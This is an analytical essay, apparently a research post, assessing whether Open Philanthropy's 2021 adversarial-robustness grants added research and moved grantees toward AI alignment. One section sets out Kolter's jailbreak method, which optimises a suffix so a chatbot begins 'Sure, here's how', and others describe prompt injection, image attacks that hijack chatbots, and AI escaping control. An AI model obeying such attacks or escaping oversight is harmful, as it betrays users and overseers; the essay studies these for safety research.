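Large public programmes can raise r for the field as a whole. Suppose a professor takes a philanthropic grant instead of applying to a government programme that funds only robustness. If the programme still spends its whole budget, the money goes to the next team on its list, which also works on robustness. The professor's laboratory does no more than it would have done anyway, but the field gains nearly the whole grant, less any difference in quality between the two teams. If the grant instead replaces an unrestricted company gift, the freed money may go to research on other subjects.

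This argument probably applies more to NSF's regular competitions than to GARD. The GARD projects at Maryland and Intel were to last four years, and DARPA planned to wind the programme down in fiscal 2024, so it had probably chosen most of its teams by 2020. A grant made in 2021 could hardly have changed which teams DARPA chose, only how those teams spent the rest of their money.

### Was there any gap to fill?

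Robustness was already a popular research topic when Open Philanthropy began its grants in the area. DARPA described "a rapidly proliferating field" of attacks on machine learning. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, a paper from Brendel's group, puts the number of proposed defences in the hundreds. DARPA told DefenseScoop that it had spent more than $2 billion on AI since 2018 through its AI Next campaign, though most of this was for other subjects. The 2021 grantees were unusually well known, which would have helped them compete for other funding.

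This evidence suggests that adversarial robustness was unlikely to have been short of researchers without Open Philanthropy. It is weaker evidence that any particular grantee would have found other funding, because more researchers compete for money in a popular field and the programmes pay for specific tasks. A funder could still make a difference by paying for research outside those tasks, supporting people who had trouble competing, or changing what a professor thought about.

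Government contracts can exclude work that a philanthropic grant would allow. TrojAI's teams had to build backdoor detectors, test them in rounds, and compare scores on a leaderboard. If a student on such a team decided after six months that detection was hopeless and wanted to study why backdoors survive retraining, the team might still owe IARPA a detector for the next round. A professor with a philanthropic grant whose only stated purpose was research on adversarial robustness could let the student switch.

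But some public funding was broader. DARPA planned to make its GARD awards as grants and cooperative agreements as well as procurement contracts, according to its *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*. Maryland's award covered theory as well as defences. DARPA also supported the testing of other people's defences. GARD produced a shared platform for such tests, and Google researchers released a set of practice defences, each based on a common idea.

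The paper from Brendel's group shows why this sort of work was useful. Its test slightly modifies a network so that every input has an adversarial example. An attack that can't find one in the modified network is too weak to show whether the original is robust. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Philanthropic money could help such a project, but DARPA was funding related work at the same time, so the flexibility of philanthropic money is, by itself, weak evidence that the grants were needed.

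About half of the 2021 money went to people early in their careers, who usually have less money to reallocate than a professor with a large group, so f was probably lower for them. This is the best reason to think that the grants added something, because it fits the kind of people Open Philanthropy chose and does not depend on unpublished projects.

The grantees had some other options. DARPA spent $17 million a year on its Young Faculty Award, which gave junior professors two-year grants. But that sum covered fifteen topics, from machine learning to models of infectious disease, so each topic averaged slightly over $1.1 million. DARPA expected winners to visit military sites and hoped they would devote a significant part of their careers to national security. Some researchers would not have wanted that. Aditi Raghunathan probably didn't qualify, because she was still a postdoctoral researcher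 at the time of her first grant. In Germany, the Emmy Noether programme had already funded Brendel's own research group.

A small grant may also lead a professor to talk to the funder, read about its concerns and mention them to students. The grant would have this effect even if other funders would have paid for every experiment. The evidence for this is good in Liang's case, because Open Philanthropy planned regular reviews and conversations with him. Open Philanthropy described no such arrangement for the 2021 robustness grants.

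DARPA was also trying to use its funding to get researchers' attention. It wanted winners of the Young Faculty Award to have "deep interactions" with its programme managers, and it paid for the military visits. If a few conversations with a funder can change a professor's interests, DARPA's staff may have been drawing the same people towards defence problems. Open Philanthropy would have needed to offer more than money to compete.

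The grants to established professors probably paid mostly for research that other sponsors would have supported in some form. The grants to early-career researchers probably made more of a difference, perhaps by letting them hire a student a year or two sooner. Nobody has published the evidence that would settle the question, such as the grantees' rejected applications or what they would have cut without the money.

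### Earlier and later grants

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute was paying for research on manipulated inputs and unfamiliar data. GARD, DARPA's dedicated programme for manipulated inputs, did not exist yet and received no money before fiscal 2019. But Open Philanthropy estimated that at most about eight of the 37 projects were funded only because of its own contribution.

By 2025 the most similar public programmes had ended or were nearly over. The budget request included no new money for GARD, the five-year grant for NSF's Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning had ended, and NSF's later programme on safe learning systems had stopped taking applications. TrojAI published its final report in February 2026. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million within five months on its 2025 call. Only part of that was for robustness, but the total was more than twice what DARPA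 had requested for GARD in 2020.

Other federal programmes may have taken over some of the work. The White House requested an additional $310 million for DARPA's AI Forward initiative in fiscal 2025, to develop trustworthy technology for national security and other needs. That description could cover robustness research, but the request doesn't show that the money was spent, and a military programme on trustworthy AI might fund little research on whether a language model competently breaks its developers' rules.

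A philanthropic grant can add more research when a laboratory has lost federal funding. In the worked example, if the share that other money would have covered falls from 90% to 50%, the same grant adds two and a half student-years of research instead of half a student-year. The laboratory may still not grow, because the grant may only keep students it would otherwise have lost. A university that loses public money also loses the overhead that came with it, and may find Open Philanthropy's 10% limit on overhead harder to accept.

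## Did the funded researchers move toward alignment?

When Open Philanthropy announced Percy Liang's grant in 2017, it said it wanted a pipeline of younger researchers and a more established field of AI safety, as well as technical progress. It did not state those field-building goals for its 2021 robustness grants, but the recipients' later careers are still a way to check whether robustness funding brought people closer to alignment.

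A professor who studied altered photographs in 2021 and is working on the safety of advanced AI in 2026 would count as having moved toward alignment, whether the change appears in their research questions, job or public statements. The grant can be credited with the move only if the move came after the grant and either similar researchers without such grants moved less often or the professor says the funding made a difference.

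Taking a job at an AI company does not by itself count as a move toward alignment, since these companies hire robustness researchers for many kinds of work. Protecting deployed language models from jailbreaks and other attacks is harder to classify, so the counts below appear both with and without it.

| Grantee of 2021 | Main topic before | Later topic | Latest confirmed post | Evidence that the grant mattered |
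|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | Adversarial training | Catastrophic risk (2023–24), then reasoning | OpenAI (2024) | Weak: he moved after the grant, but also after ChatGPT |
| Zico Kolter | Certified defences | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, safer training | Carnegie Mellon, OpenAI's board, Gray Swan | Weak: he points to language models |
| David Wagner | Breaking defences | Security of language-model systems | UC Berkeley | None found |
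| Dawn Song | Attacks on physical objects | Security of language-model systems | UC Berkeley | None found |
| Matthias Hein | Testing defences | Attacks on models that handle pictures and text | Tübingen | None found |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Distribution shift | Data sets, generalisation, language models | Stanford | None found |
| Wieland Brendel | Attacks, shortcuts | — | Max Planck group (2022) | None found |
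| Dimitris Tsipras | Adversarial training | — | Co-author of an OpenAI report (2024) | None found |
| Shibani Santurkar | Fragile features | Opinions in language models (2023) | — | Weak: she credits the grant with support |
| Robin Jia | Attacks on text | — | — | None found |
| Cihang Xie | Adversarial training | Includes jailbreaks | UC Santa Cruz | None found |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Certified defences | Adversarial examples (2022) | Carnegie Mellon (2022) | None found |

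(A dash means that the entry is unconfirmed.)

### Mądry's year at Preparedness

Mądry made the sharpest shift toward alignment, and it was short. In March 2023, at least 21 months after his grant, he still described his aim as understanding machine learning "from a robustness and deployability perspective" in a biography for a congressional hearing, *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT* (2023). Later that year he set up OpenAI's Preparedness team to evaluate models for catastrophic risks before their release.

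In 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry from his AI safety role to research on reasoning, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. OpenAI told its staff that this was a bigger role within the research organisation, though Palazzolo thought it looked much less prominent. NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* confirms the change, citing unnamed sources. Mądry's undated home page lists him as on leave from MIT and working at OpenAI, but doesn't specify what he works on.

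He therefore passes the test for about a year. His departure from Preparedness appears to have been the company's decision, so it is poor evidence that he had lost interest in catastrophic risk. There is also little reason to credit the grant for his arrival, because he seems to have continued his earlier research for most of two years before the company offered him a different job.

### Kolter is pulled back in

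Kolter has explained his choices at more length than any other grantee. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, he said he had worked on adversarial attacks for a long time and "thought I was finally out", until something pulled him back (Kolter 2023). He was joking, and a single remark is limited evidence. But he had received a three-year grant for adversarial robustness in 2021, so if the joke is even roughly true, the grant had not kept him interested in the subject, and language models revived his interest.

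The work that drew him back shows how much of the older research carried over. His team wanted to make a chatbot answer a request q that it had learned to refuse. They added a suffix s, a string of words and fragments, and chose it so that the model would probably begin its reply with agreeable words such as "Sure, here's how". If those words are t₁ to t_k, the problem is

$$\max_{s}\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p\,(t_i \mid q, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

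Once the model's reply begins with agreement, it usually continues with the harmful answer, so the attacker doesn't have to specify that answer.

Since words can't change by small amounts, the program uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist of about 20 promising replacements for each position in the suffix. Then it runs the model on each candidate, with one replacement made, and keeps the best. For a suffix of 20 pieces that means 400 trials at every step. The gradients are available only for models whose parameters are public, so the team optimised one suffix against several such models and many requests at once, and pasted the result into ChatGPT. Kolter said that his live demonstration, on an older version, worked about half the time. (It worked at the first attempt.)

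Kolter did not know why the attack carried over to a model whose internals his team had never seen. His best guess was that the models had learned from similar text, which he explained using Mądry's idea of features that help a model but mean nothing to people. The subject of his research changed between 2021 and 2023, but he was still asking much the same question: what is the worst input, and can it be found automatically?

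Kolter's statements moved further toward alignment than his research did. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, a conversation with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, he describes three dangers in the order in which he expects them to become serious. The first is prompt injection, in which outsiders manipulate someone's AI system, for example by emailing an AI assistant instructions to send out its owner's private letters. Later, users may turn more capable systems to malicious ends, such as making biological weapons. Finally, AI systems may escape human control.

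Kolter said he worked mainly on the first two and did little academic work on the third. Loss of control had long seemed "very hypothetical" to him, but he now found it much more tangible and no longer thought the research on it speculative. He thought systems that follow directions better would be easier to control, but that this would not solve the whole problem.

By then he was on OpenAI's board. He chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which had four members and the authority to halt the release of new systems when the Associated Press interviewed him (Fortune, 2025). He said in the interview that the committee was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential ones. The OpenAI Foundation still named him as chair in September 2026, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee.

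OpenAI's reasons for appointing Kolter included his early methods for guaranteed robustness and his 2023 work on language models. Robustness research can evidently lead to a position with real power over the safety of advanced AI. But the robustness methods date from 2017, four years before the grant.

### Two, six or eight of the twelve

| What counts as a move | Grantees who moved |
|---|---|
| Research, duties or statements on catastrophic risk or loss of control | 2: Mądry, Kolter |
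| Also securing models already in use | 6: adds Wagner, Song, Hein, Xie |
| Also any work for OpenAI or Anthropic | 8: adds Tsipras, Schmidt |

Under the narrowest rule, the count falls to one if only lasting moves count, because nothing confirms that Mądry returned to work on catastrophic risk after 2024. No row includes Santurkar, Brendel, Jia or Raghunathan, some of whom may also have moved, so all the figures are minimums.

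The four grantees the second rule adds applied their existing skills to new models. Wagner and Song were security researchers before the grants and have since worked on the security of language-model systems. Hein's group moved from image classifiers to models that handle both images and text, and in 2026 it published an attack on these models' longer conversations. Xie's group wrote the jailbreak paper that used free computing time from the Center for AI Safety, so a safety funder did support that work, though not through the 2021 grant.

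The third rule is too generous. The bibliography dblp lists the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on one of its models, among Tsipras's publications. A credit on the report shows that a person contributed to the model or its evaluation, but not which. The very long author list includes Hadi Salman, another of Mądry's former students, who describes himself on his home page as a research lead "working on advancing the frontier of large language models". It also includes Daniel Selsam, whose work on bug-free learning software had support from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme.

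Schmidt's case is similar. Stanford Data Science's *Meet New SDS Faculty Ludwig Schmidt at the Causal Science Center Conference* mentions research roles at Anthropic in the past tense, but his social media profile lists him as a current member of its technical staff. Neither source describes what he did there. Stanford University's *Ludwig Schmidt* lists his interests as data sets, reliable generalisation and language models, and in 2025 his group released an open data set for training models to reason. The work on reliable generalisation continues his research on distribution shift, while the data sets mostly help people build more capable models. On the public evidence, Schmidt, who received the second largest of the twelve grants, moved toward mainstream language-model research.

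Santurkar is the only grantee who clearly credits the money. She writes on her home page that a Google fellowship and "an Open Philanthropy early career grant" supported her research, but she does not say there that her research changed direction. The papers she lists from 2023 include a study with Liang and others of whose opinions language models reflect. It could loosely be called alignment research, because it concerns whose values a system has picked up, but it has little to do with the catastrophes that worried the funder.

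### Is securing a chatbot alignment work?

Most of the difference between two and six depends on whether one counts work on jailbreaks and prompt injection. Dan Hendrycks, who won an Open Phil AI Fellowship in 2020, gives a good reason to count at least the jailbreaks. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he describes tests of whether AI systems can talk someone through making or altering a virus in a laboratory. If they can, he argues, the people able to do it might go from a few hundred trained virologists to anyone who can jailbreak an AI system. Resistance to jailbreaks would then help prevent ordinary users from causing a catastrophe.

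Kolter told Shlegeris that companies have a clear business reason to fix prompt injection, because nobody will use an AI agent that occasionally uploads their financial records. He was not arguing against the work, but his point is the best argument against funding it philanthropically. A philanthropist who wants to pay for neglected research should expect companies to pay for this work themselves.

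Gray Swan, the security company Kolter co-founded, shows how far commercial robustness can be from alignment. It sells testing tools to AI developers, but its products for making models robust are aimed at ordinary businesses. One of Kolter's examples is a customer-service chatbot that should not write computer code for a customer. A company may reasonably call that a safety problem, but it has no bearing on whether an AI system will pursue goals of its own.

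Only some of this research should count as a move toward alignment, depending on how much harm a successful attack could cause. Kolter's 2025 conference talk, *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, covered resistance to jailbreaks, safer pretraining and ways to stop people copying a model's abilities by training on its outputs. The first two could matter a great deal if models become able to help with weapons. But all of this research is weak evidence of the grants' influence, because companies wanted the same work done.

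### Liang, the fellows and the students

At first glance, the fellows seem to have moved further toward alignment. The table below lists Liang and the eight Open Phil AI Fellows whose biographies mentioned adversarial robustness, distribution shift or verification.

| Person and year of award | Interest at the time | Later work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang (2017) | Robustness, uncertainty, goals stated in language | Opinions in language models (2023) | Already shared the funder's interests |
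| Felix Berkenkamp (2018) | Safe learning for robots | — | — |
| Aditi Raghunathan (2018) | Adversarial robustness | Adversarial examples (2022) | None confirmed |
| Julius Adebayo (2019) | Distribution shift | — | — |
| Dan Hendrycks (2020) | Distribution shift | Misuse of biology; directs the Center for AI Safety | Toward catastrophic risk |
| Adam Gleave (2022) | Value learning, attacks on agents | Co-founded FAR.AI | Already there |
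| Cassidy Laidlaw (2022) | Alignment, unforeseen attacks | — | Already there |
| Johannes Treutlein (2022) | Safety of increasingly capable AI | — | Already there |
| Maksym Andriushchenko (2022) | Robustness, reliability | Jailbreaks of language models | Toward securing models |

Gleave has probably influenced the field more than the other three from 2022. His non-profit, FAR.AI, does technical safety research and brings researchers together, and it published the talk and the conversation in which Kolter explained his thinking. But Gleave was already studying how AI systems learn human values when he won the fellowship, so the award cannot have led him to that work.

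Open Philanthropy also described Laidlaw as interested in methods for aligning AI with human values, and Treutlein as wanting AI systems to remain safe as their capabilities increase. Only Andriushchenko's biography was limited to robustness, reliability and generalisation, so a move toward alignment would be informative mainly in his case. He had worked with Hein on adversarial robustness before his PhD and later studied jailbreaks, moving to newer models as Hein's own group did.

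Students in the funded laboratories are harder to trace, because records of grants to professors seldom name them. Mądry's group provides two clear cases, both of whom went to OpenAI. Salman went to advance language models, whereas Saachi Jain, who finished her PhD with Mądry, led the team that trains models to be safe and reliable. In July 2026 she was due to become interim head of safety systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

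The following month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Jain, Mądry's former student, thus became responsible for much of the work Mądry had been hired to start.

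For a field-builder, this is a very good result from one laboratory. But Jain says that fellowships from Two Sigma and Apple supported her doctoral research. Mądry's grant may still have paid for her computing time or for colleagues who worked with her, but no public record shows this, and she might have had much the same career without it. A current doctoral student in Kolter's group who studies safe language models also has funding from elsewhere, through an NSF fellowship.

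### Robustness researchers without the grants

If similar researchers without safety funding moved toward alignment just as often, the grants probably had little effect on who moved. Three researchers who were not funded by the 2021 grants are fairly easy to trace for comparison.

| Researcher | Background in robustness | Later work | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini | Broke defences of image classifiers | AI security, including language models | Worked in industry, where university grants do not reach |
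| Alexander Robey | PhD on robust deep learning, Pennsylvania | Jailbreaks, safer pretraining | Later joined Kolter's group |
| Eric Wong | Certified defences with Kolter | Safe and trustworthy AI | Also wrote papers with Mądry |

All three turned to the safety or security of language models, at least in a broad sense. The Cognitive Revolution's 2025 podcast *The Adversarial Mind* introduces Carlini as a security researcher at Google DeepMind and follows his work from attacks on image classifiers to the difficulty of defending AI systems in general. He was also one of Rando's co-authors on the 2025 paper about why language models have made adversarial problems harder.

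Robey is the closest match to a student in a funded group. He received his doctorate in 2024 for a dissertation on robust deep learning, and he lists an Amazon fellowship for work on fair and trustworthy AI. By 2025 he had published on making robots disobey their safety rules and had given a tutorial on jailbreaks. His route looks very much like that of the people Open Philanthropy funded. But he then became a postdoctoral researcher with Kolter and an affiliate of Gray Swan, so he may have benefited indirectly from the grant if it strengthened Kolter's group.

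Wong is the least satisfactory example of the three. He had trained with Kolter and wrote several papers with Mądry around the time of Mądry's grant, which could have paid for part of his work. The University of Pennsylvania lists safe and trustworthy AI as one of his research areas. The papers it lists for him include one on making language models forget copyrighted text, which addresses a legal problem more than the risk of extinction.

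The comparison does not show that the grants held people back, even though all three unfunded researchers moved and only six of the twelve grantees did. If the true share of unfunded researchers who moved were only 37%, all three people in a sample this size would still have moved about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The sample also favours people who moved, because a robustness researcher who went into weather forecasting would not appear on a podcast about AI defences or in Kolter's laboratory, and would be easy to miss. None of the three is known to have taken up loss of control, but only two of the twelve grantees meet the narrow rule, and one of them, Kolter, does little research on the subject.

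A proper comparison would start with a list of researchers from before the grants, such as everyone who published on robustness at the main conferences in 2019 and 2020, and follow all of them to the present. Nobody appears to have done this. For now, the existing comparison is mainly evidence against the claim that robustness researchers needed safety money to become interested in language models.

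### Why else would they have moved?

The simplest explanation for the shift is the arrival of capable language models. Researchers who study how models fail usually want to study the models people use, and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 those were increasingly chatbots. The few dated records are consistent with this explanation. Raghunathan's grant of July 2022 was still for adversarial examples, Mądry's biography had not changed by March 2023, and Kolter presented his attack on ChatGPT at the end of 2023. If the 2021 grants had caused the shift, we would expect more signs of it in the first year or so. But research takes time to appear, so a slower effect is still possible.

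Hiring by AI companies explains some of the rest. It is the obvious reason Mądry turned to catastrophic risk and later away from it. OpenAI has also paid people who stayed at university. One of Hein's doctoral students freelanced for the company between 2023 and 2025, attacking new models to find their faults. The prospect of such work may persuade a student deciding what to study at least as much as a funder's concern about the long-term future does.

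These explanations do not exclude an effect of the grants, which may have made some people readier to respond when the models changed. Let p₀ be the share of grantees who would have moved anyway and p₁ the share who moved with the grant. If the grant never put anyone off, the share of the observed moves that it caused is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose that half of the grantees moved toward alignment and that 40% of all grantees would have moved without the grants. The grants then caused a fifth of the moves, or about one of the six on the wider count. The 40% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If 25% would have moved anyway, the grants caused three of the six.

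The main difficulty in judging whether funding moved the fellows and Liang toward alignment is that Open Philanthropy looked for people who already shared its interests. Jacob Steinhardt, whose group it funded later, was even more committed. When he was finishing his PhD with Liang, he wrote on his home page that one of his main interests was machine learning that is provably secure against all attacks of a stated kind. He planned to spend time at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI before taking up his post at Berkeley. His later work on AI safety shows that Open Philanthropy could recognise a committed researcher.

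Kolter fits that explanation less well. He says he long regarded loss of control as hypothetical and the research on it as speculative, so Open Philanthropy had supported someone who did not yet share its main worry. He says he has since come to share it because the danger began to look more real.

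## Was the funded research useful for safety, or was it ordinary machine learning?

A researcher's later career is a poor guide to whether the research was useful, so the papers have to be judged on their findings. Zico Kolter still thought loss of control over AI was hypothetical when he published certified defences, but those defences could help prevent it.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a list of papers from its robustness grants, so the best evidence of what it funded is the papers' acknowledgements. Two papers that list it as a sponsor differ greatly in their value for safety. One helped to set the standard for testing defences, and the other reduced the resources needed to train image models. Other papers by the 2021 grantees show what kind of research they did, but many credit other sponsors.

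### Planting a failure to test the test

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr thanks Open Philanthropy for a gift. His co-authors Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry, who received their own grants a year later, credit public funders. The team broke 13 defences, which had looked strong mostly because their inventors had tested them with poor attacks. Breaking defences one at a time is slow and requires an expert each time.

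Brendel and Tramèr later worked with Roland Zimmermann and Nicholas Carlini on a way to identify a weak attack without first developing a stronger one. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, they deliberately introduced failures into each network and checked whether the attack found them.

For each picture, their program makes many randomly altered copies. Some lie well inside the attacker's limit ε and others lie exactly on it. The program keeps the whole network except its last layer, and trains a new last layer to answer 0 for the inner copies and 1 for those on the limit. If the new layer gets every copy right, the original picture receives a 0, and each copy on the limit is a successful attack by construction. (If it doesn't, the program skips that picture.) The researchers then run the original attack on this new model h and calculate

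$$\text{test score} = \frac{\text{pictures for which the attack finds an allowed } x' \text{ with } h(x')\neq h(x)}{\text{pictures tested}}$$

An adequate attack should score close to 1, and the team set the pass mark at 0.95. They also tried a similar number of random changes, because passing the test would not show that the attack was adequate if random guessing could pass too.

Two of the 13 defences the researchers examined had not been broken before. For one of them, the original attack scored 0.04, although there was a failure to be found in every picture. The researchers traced this to code that let the model's behaviour shift during the attack. After they fixed the code and gave the attack 75 steps instead of 20, it scored 1.0, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence was supposed to detect altered pictures, but the original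 attack had ignored the detector. A better attack cut the defence's measured robustness from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so a pass does not prove that an evaluation is sound. In one, the attack worked, but the defence's inventors had aimed it at the model's own answer instead of the correct one, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, the planted failures were so easy to find that random changes found more than three-quarters of them.

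The idea is also useful beyond images. A company that searches an AI system for dangerous behaviour and finds none may have a safe system or a weak search, and it could plant a known fault to test the search. Researchers working on language models have also adopted the older demand for adaptive attacks, and a 2025 paper used the record of failed defences to argue for more measurable goals in work on chatbots. This is the best reply to the claim that robustness research on images was a dead end, because standards of evidence developed for older models can still apply to newer ones.

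But although the paper on the planting test appeared the year after Brendel's grant, its acknowledgements list German public funders and a doctoral school, not Open Philanthropy. He may have spent the grant on something else. The test has perhaps the strongest case for being useful to safety of all the grantees' work discussed here, but Open Philanthropy can take little credit for it.

### An image reader that is harder to fool

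Matthias Hein's group produced a component that other people can install. Many chatbots that accept pictures rely on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a caption that fits it. An attacker can make such a chatbot reply with text the attacker chose, such as a link to a fraudulent website, by changing a photograph too slightly for a user to notice.

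Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained the half of CLIP that reads pictures. They wanted an altered picture to produce nearly the same numbers as the original CLIP gives for the unaltered one:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{i}\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

Here φ_org is the original image reader, φ is the new one, and z is any version of the picture x_i in which no pixel has changed by more than ε. This is the adversarial training formula of Mądry and colleagues with a different loss that needs no labels. The new reader produces roughly the same numbers for ordinary pictures as the original, so a developer can put it into an existing chatbot without retraining the rest. The retraining took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

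The team tried to make the chatbot LLaVA produce six sentences, using 25 pictures for each. With the original CLIP, all 150 attempts succeeded. With the retrained CLIP, none did, even when the attack could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. But LLaVA's average score on four ordinary tasks fell from 76.2 to 65.0, and it more often reported objects that were not in the picture. A milder version of the training kept the average at 71.1, but three of the 150 attacks succeeded.

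These figures are more credible than those for many earlier defences because the team ran 10,000 steps of an attack from Hein's AutoAttack package. They found that the attack was much less successful with only 500 steps, so a shorter test would have underestimated the danger. The new reader also made it harder to get harmful answers by altering pictures, though Schlarmann and colleagues call that part of their evaluation preliminary.

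Others have since built on the method. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) treats it as one of the main existing approaches and tries to overcome its limits. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies adversarial training to the half of CLIP that processes text. The paper trains the two halves separately and warns that an attacker who alters a picture and its text together might still succeed.

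The benefit is protection against fraud and misinformation, which are quite different from the catastrophes that concerned the funder. The research could matter more for AI agents that act on what they see. One of the six sentences was a command to send an email, which a chatbot with access to an email account might carry out. It is unconfirmed whether Hein's grant helped pay for the work.

### Cheaper training

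Cihang Xie's group thanked Open Philanthropy for a gift in *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023), which proposes no defence. The group was looking for a way to train models like CLIP with less computation. Such a model divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and processes them all. Shrinking the picture to 64 by 64 pixels first leaves only 16 patches, which makes training much faster, but the model learns less from each picture. Surprisingly, larger models lose less this way. Shrinking the pictures lowered the ImageNet accuracy of the smallest model they tested by 6.2 percentage points and that of the largest by only 3.0.

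They therefore trained large models on tiny images, then briefly on larger ones. One of these models reached 67.8% on ImageNet after 628 hours of processor time. A model from OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP, had needed about 10,700 hours to reach 67.1%. Their best model reached 83.0%, a record for open models of this kind, with about a thirty-third of the computation OpenCLIP used to reach 80.1%. Some of that improvement came from better training data. In a comparison on the same data, a smaller model roughly matched OpenCLIP's accuracy (77.9% against 78.0%) with about a fifteenth of the computation.

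The team estimated that last saving at about 5,230 processor-days. At a hypothetical $2 an hour, it would be worth about $250,000, close to the $265,000 that Open Philanthropy gave Xie's university in 2021. Li and colleagues hoped that cheaper training would let more academics study these models, which would help robustness groups too. They also wrote that the findings could lead to even larger models, particularly for people who already have a lot of computing power.

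The paper from Xie's group contributed to AI capabilities, but probably only a little. Another group had already sped up CLIP training by hiding parts of each picture, and a third published the idea of shrinking pictures at about the same time. Developers would soon have had a similar method without Xie's group. The same reasoning applies to the benefits of funding defences, since other sponsors would probably have paid for many of them.

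Ludwig Schmidt, who received the second largest grant of 2021, co-created OpenCLIP. His grant may have paid for some of his work on large image-text models, but this is unconfirmed. If it did, the share of the robustness money that went towards more capable models would be considerably larger than Xie's case alone suggests.

### The case that the grants were a subsidy

The most serious version of the charge doesn't depend on anyone having been dishonest. Machine-learning professors study problems their colleagues recognise, because those problems lead to publications and jobs. A safety funder then funds work on one of these problems because it thinks the work will help with safety. Whether or not the professors agree, their next paper will be much the same. Some of the papers will also make AI more capable, and the funder will have contributed to the danger it is worried about.

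The writings of Dan Hendrycks, who held an Open Phil AI Fellowship, show that the same research can be described in two ways. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), written for academics, listed robustness as one of four problems ready for research, alongside monitoring, alignment and the hazards of deployment. In 2022 Hendrycks covered many of the same topics in a series of forum posts, *Pragmatic AI Safety*, this time as ways to reduce existential risk. He explained that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk.

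If the same topic can be presented as ordinary to one audience and as existential to another, the label "safety" carries little information about the research. That supports the charge of relabelling, although the charge concerns people who claim a safety motive they lack, and Hendrycks was playing down one he had. A funder can't tell these cases apart from a title or an abstract. After reviewing the 2015 grants, Open Philanthropy was already worried about work that was relevant in name only.

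The evidence on whether the research followed fashion is mixed. Researchers proposed hundreds of defences against small changes to pixels, but few held up. This looks more like researchers following each other than a considered response to risk. The later move to CLIP also followed the field, but popularity was a reasonable basis for choosing CLIP, because a defence is more useful if it protects a model that many products contain. Popularity was a worse reason to keep working on small pixel changes, because few real attackers need to keep their changes small.

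*Pragmatic AI Safety* offers a rule for judging the third part of the charge. It aimed to bring many more machine-learning researchers into safety, and one of its three principles was to minimise "capabilities externalities", the side effects of safety research that speed up AI in general. Robust CLIP satisfies the rule because it makes a chatbot slightly worse at ordinary tasks, and the planting test satisfies it too. The paper on cheaper training does not, and neither does Xie's earlier finding that a form of adversarial training makes classifiers more accurate on ordinary pictures.

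Xie's group broke no promise by publishing these results, since Open Philanthropy often let researchers follow their own judgement. This is a good defence of the researchers but a weaker one of Open Philanthropy, which could have asked them to follow the rule in *Pragmatic AI Safety* or a similar one and does not appear to have done so in 2021.

### Does robustness improve by itself?

In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), Hendrycks and his colleagues looked for a way to settle such disputes with data by asking which safety tests simply measure how capable a model is. The title means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The paper lists researchers framing their work to appeal to grantmakers as one cause.

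They began with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including school mathematics and medical questions. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then found the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. This combination accounted for about 71% of all the variation, so the researchers used it as each model's capabilities score. They ranked the models by that score and again by their results on a safety test, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

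$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of models and d_i is the difference between a model's two ranks. The formula assumes no ties. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 on a safety test. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. If they instead rank 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 on the safety test, the sum is 26 and ρ is −30%. In the first case, a developer could expect a better safety result just from building a more capable model.

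Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%. For image models, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet.

| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language questions that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
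| AdvGLUE | Typos, swapped words and paraphrases | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger changes of wording | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks (three kinds) | Prompts designed to get forbidden answers | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Gradient attack on ImageNet | Small changes to pixels | −41.8% |

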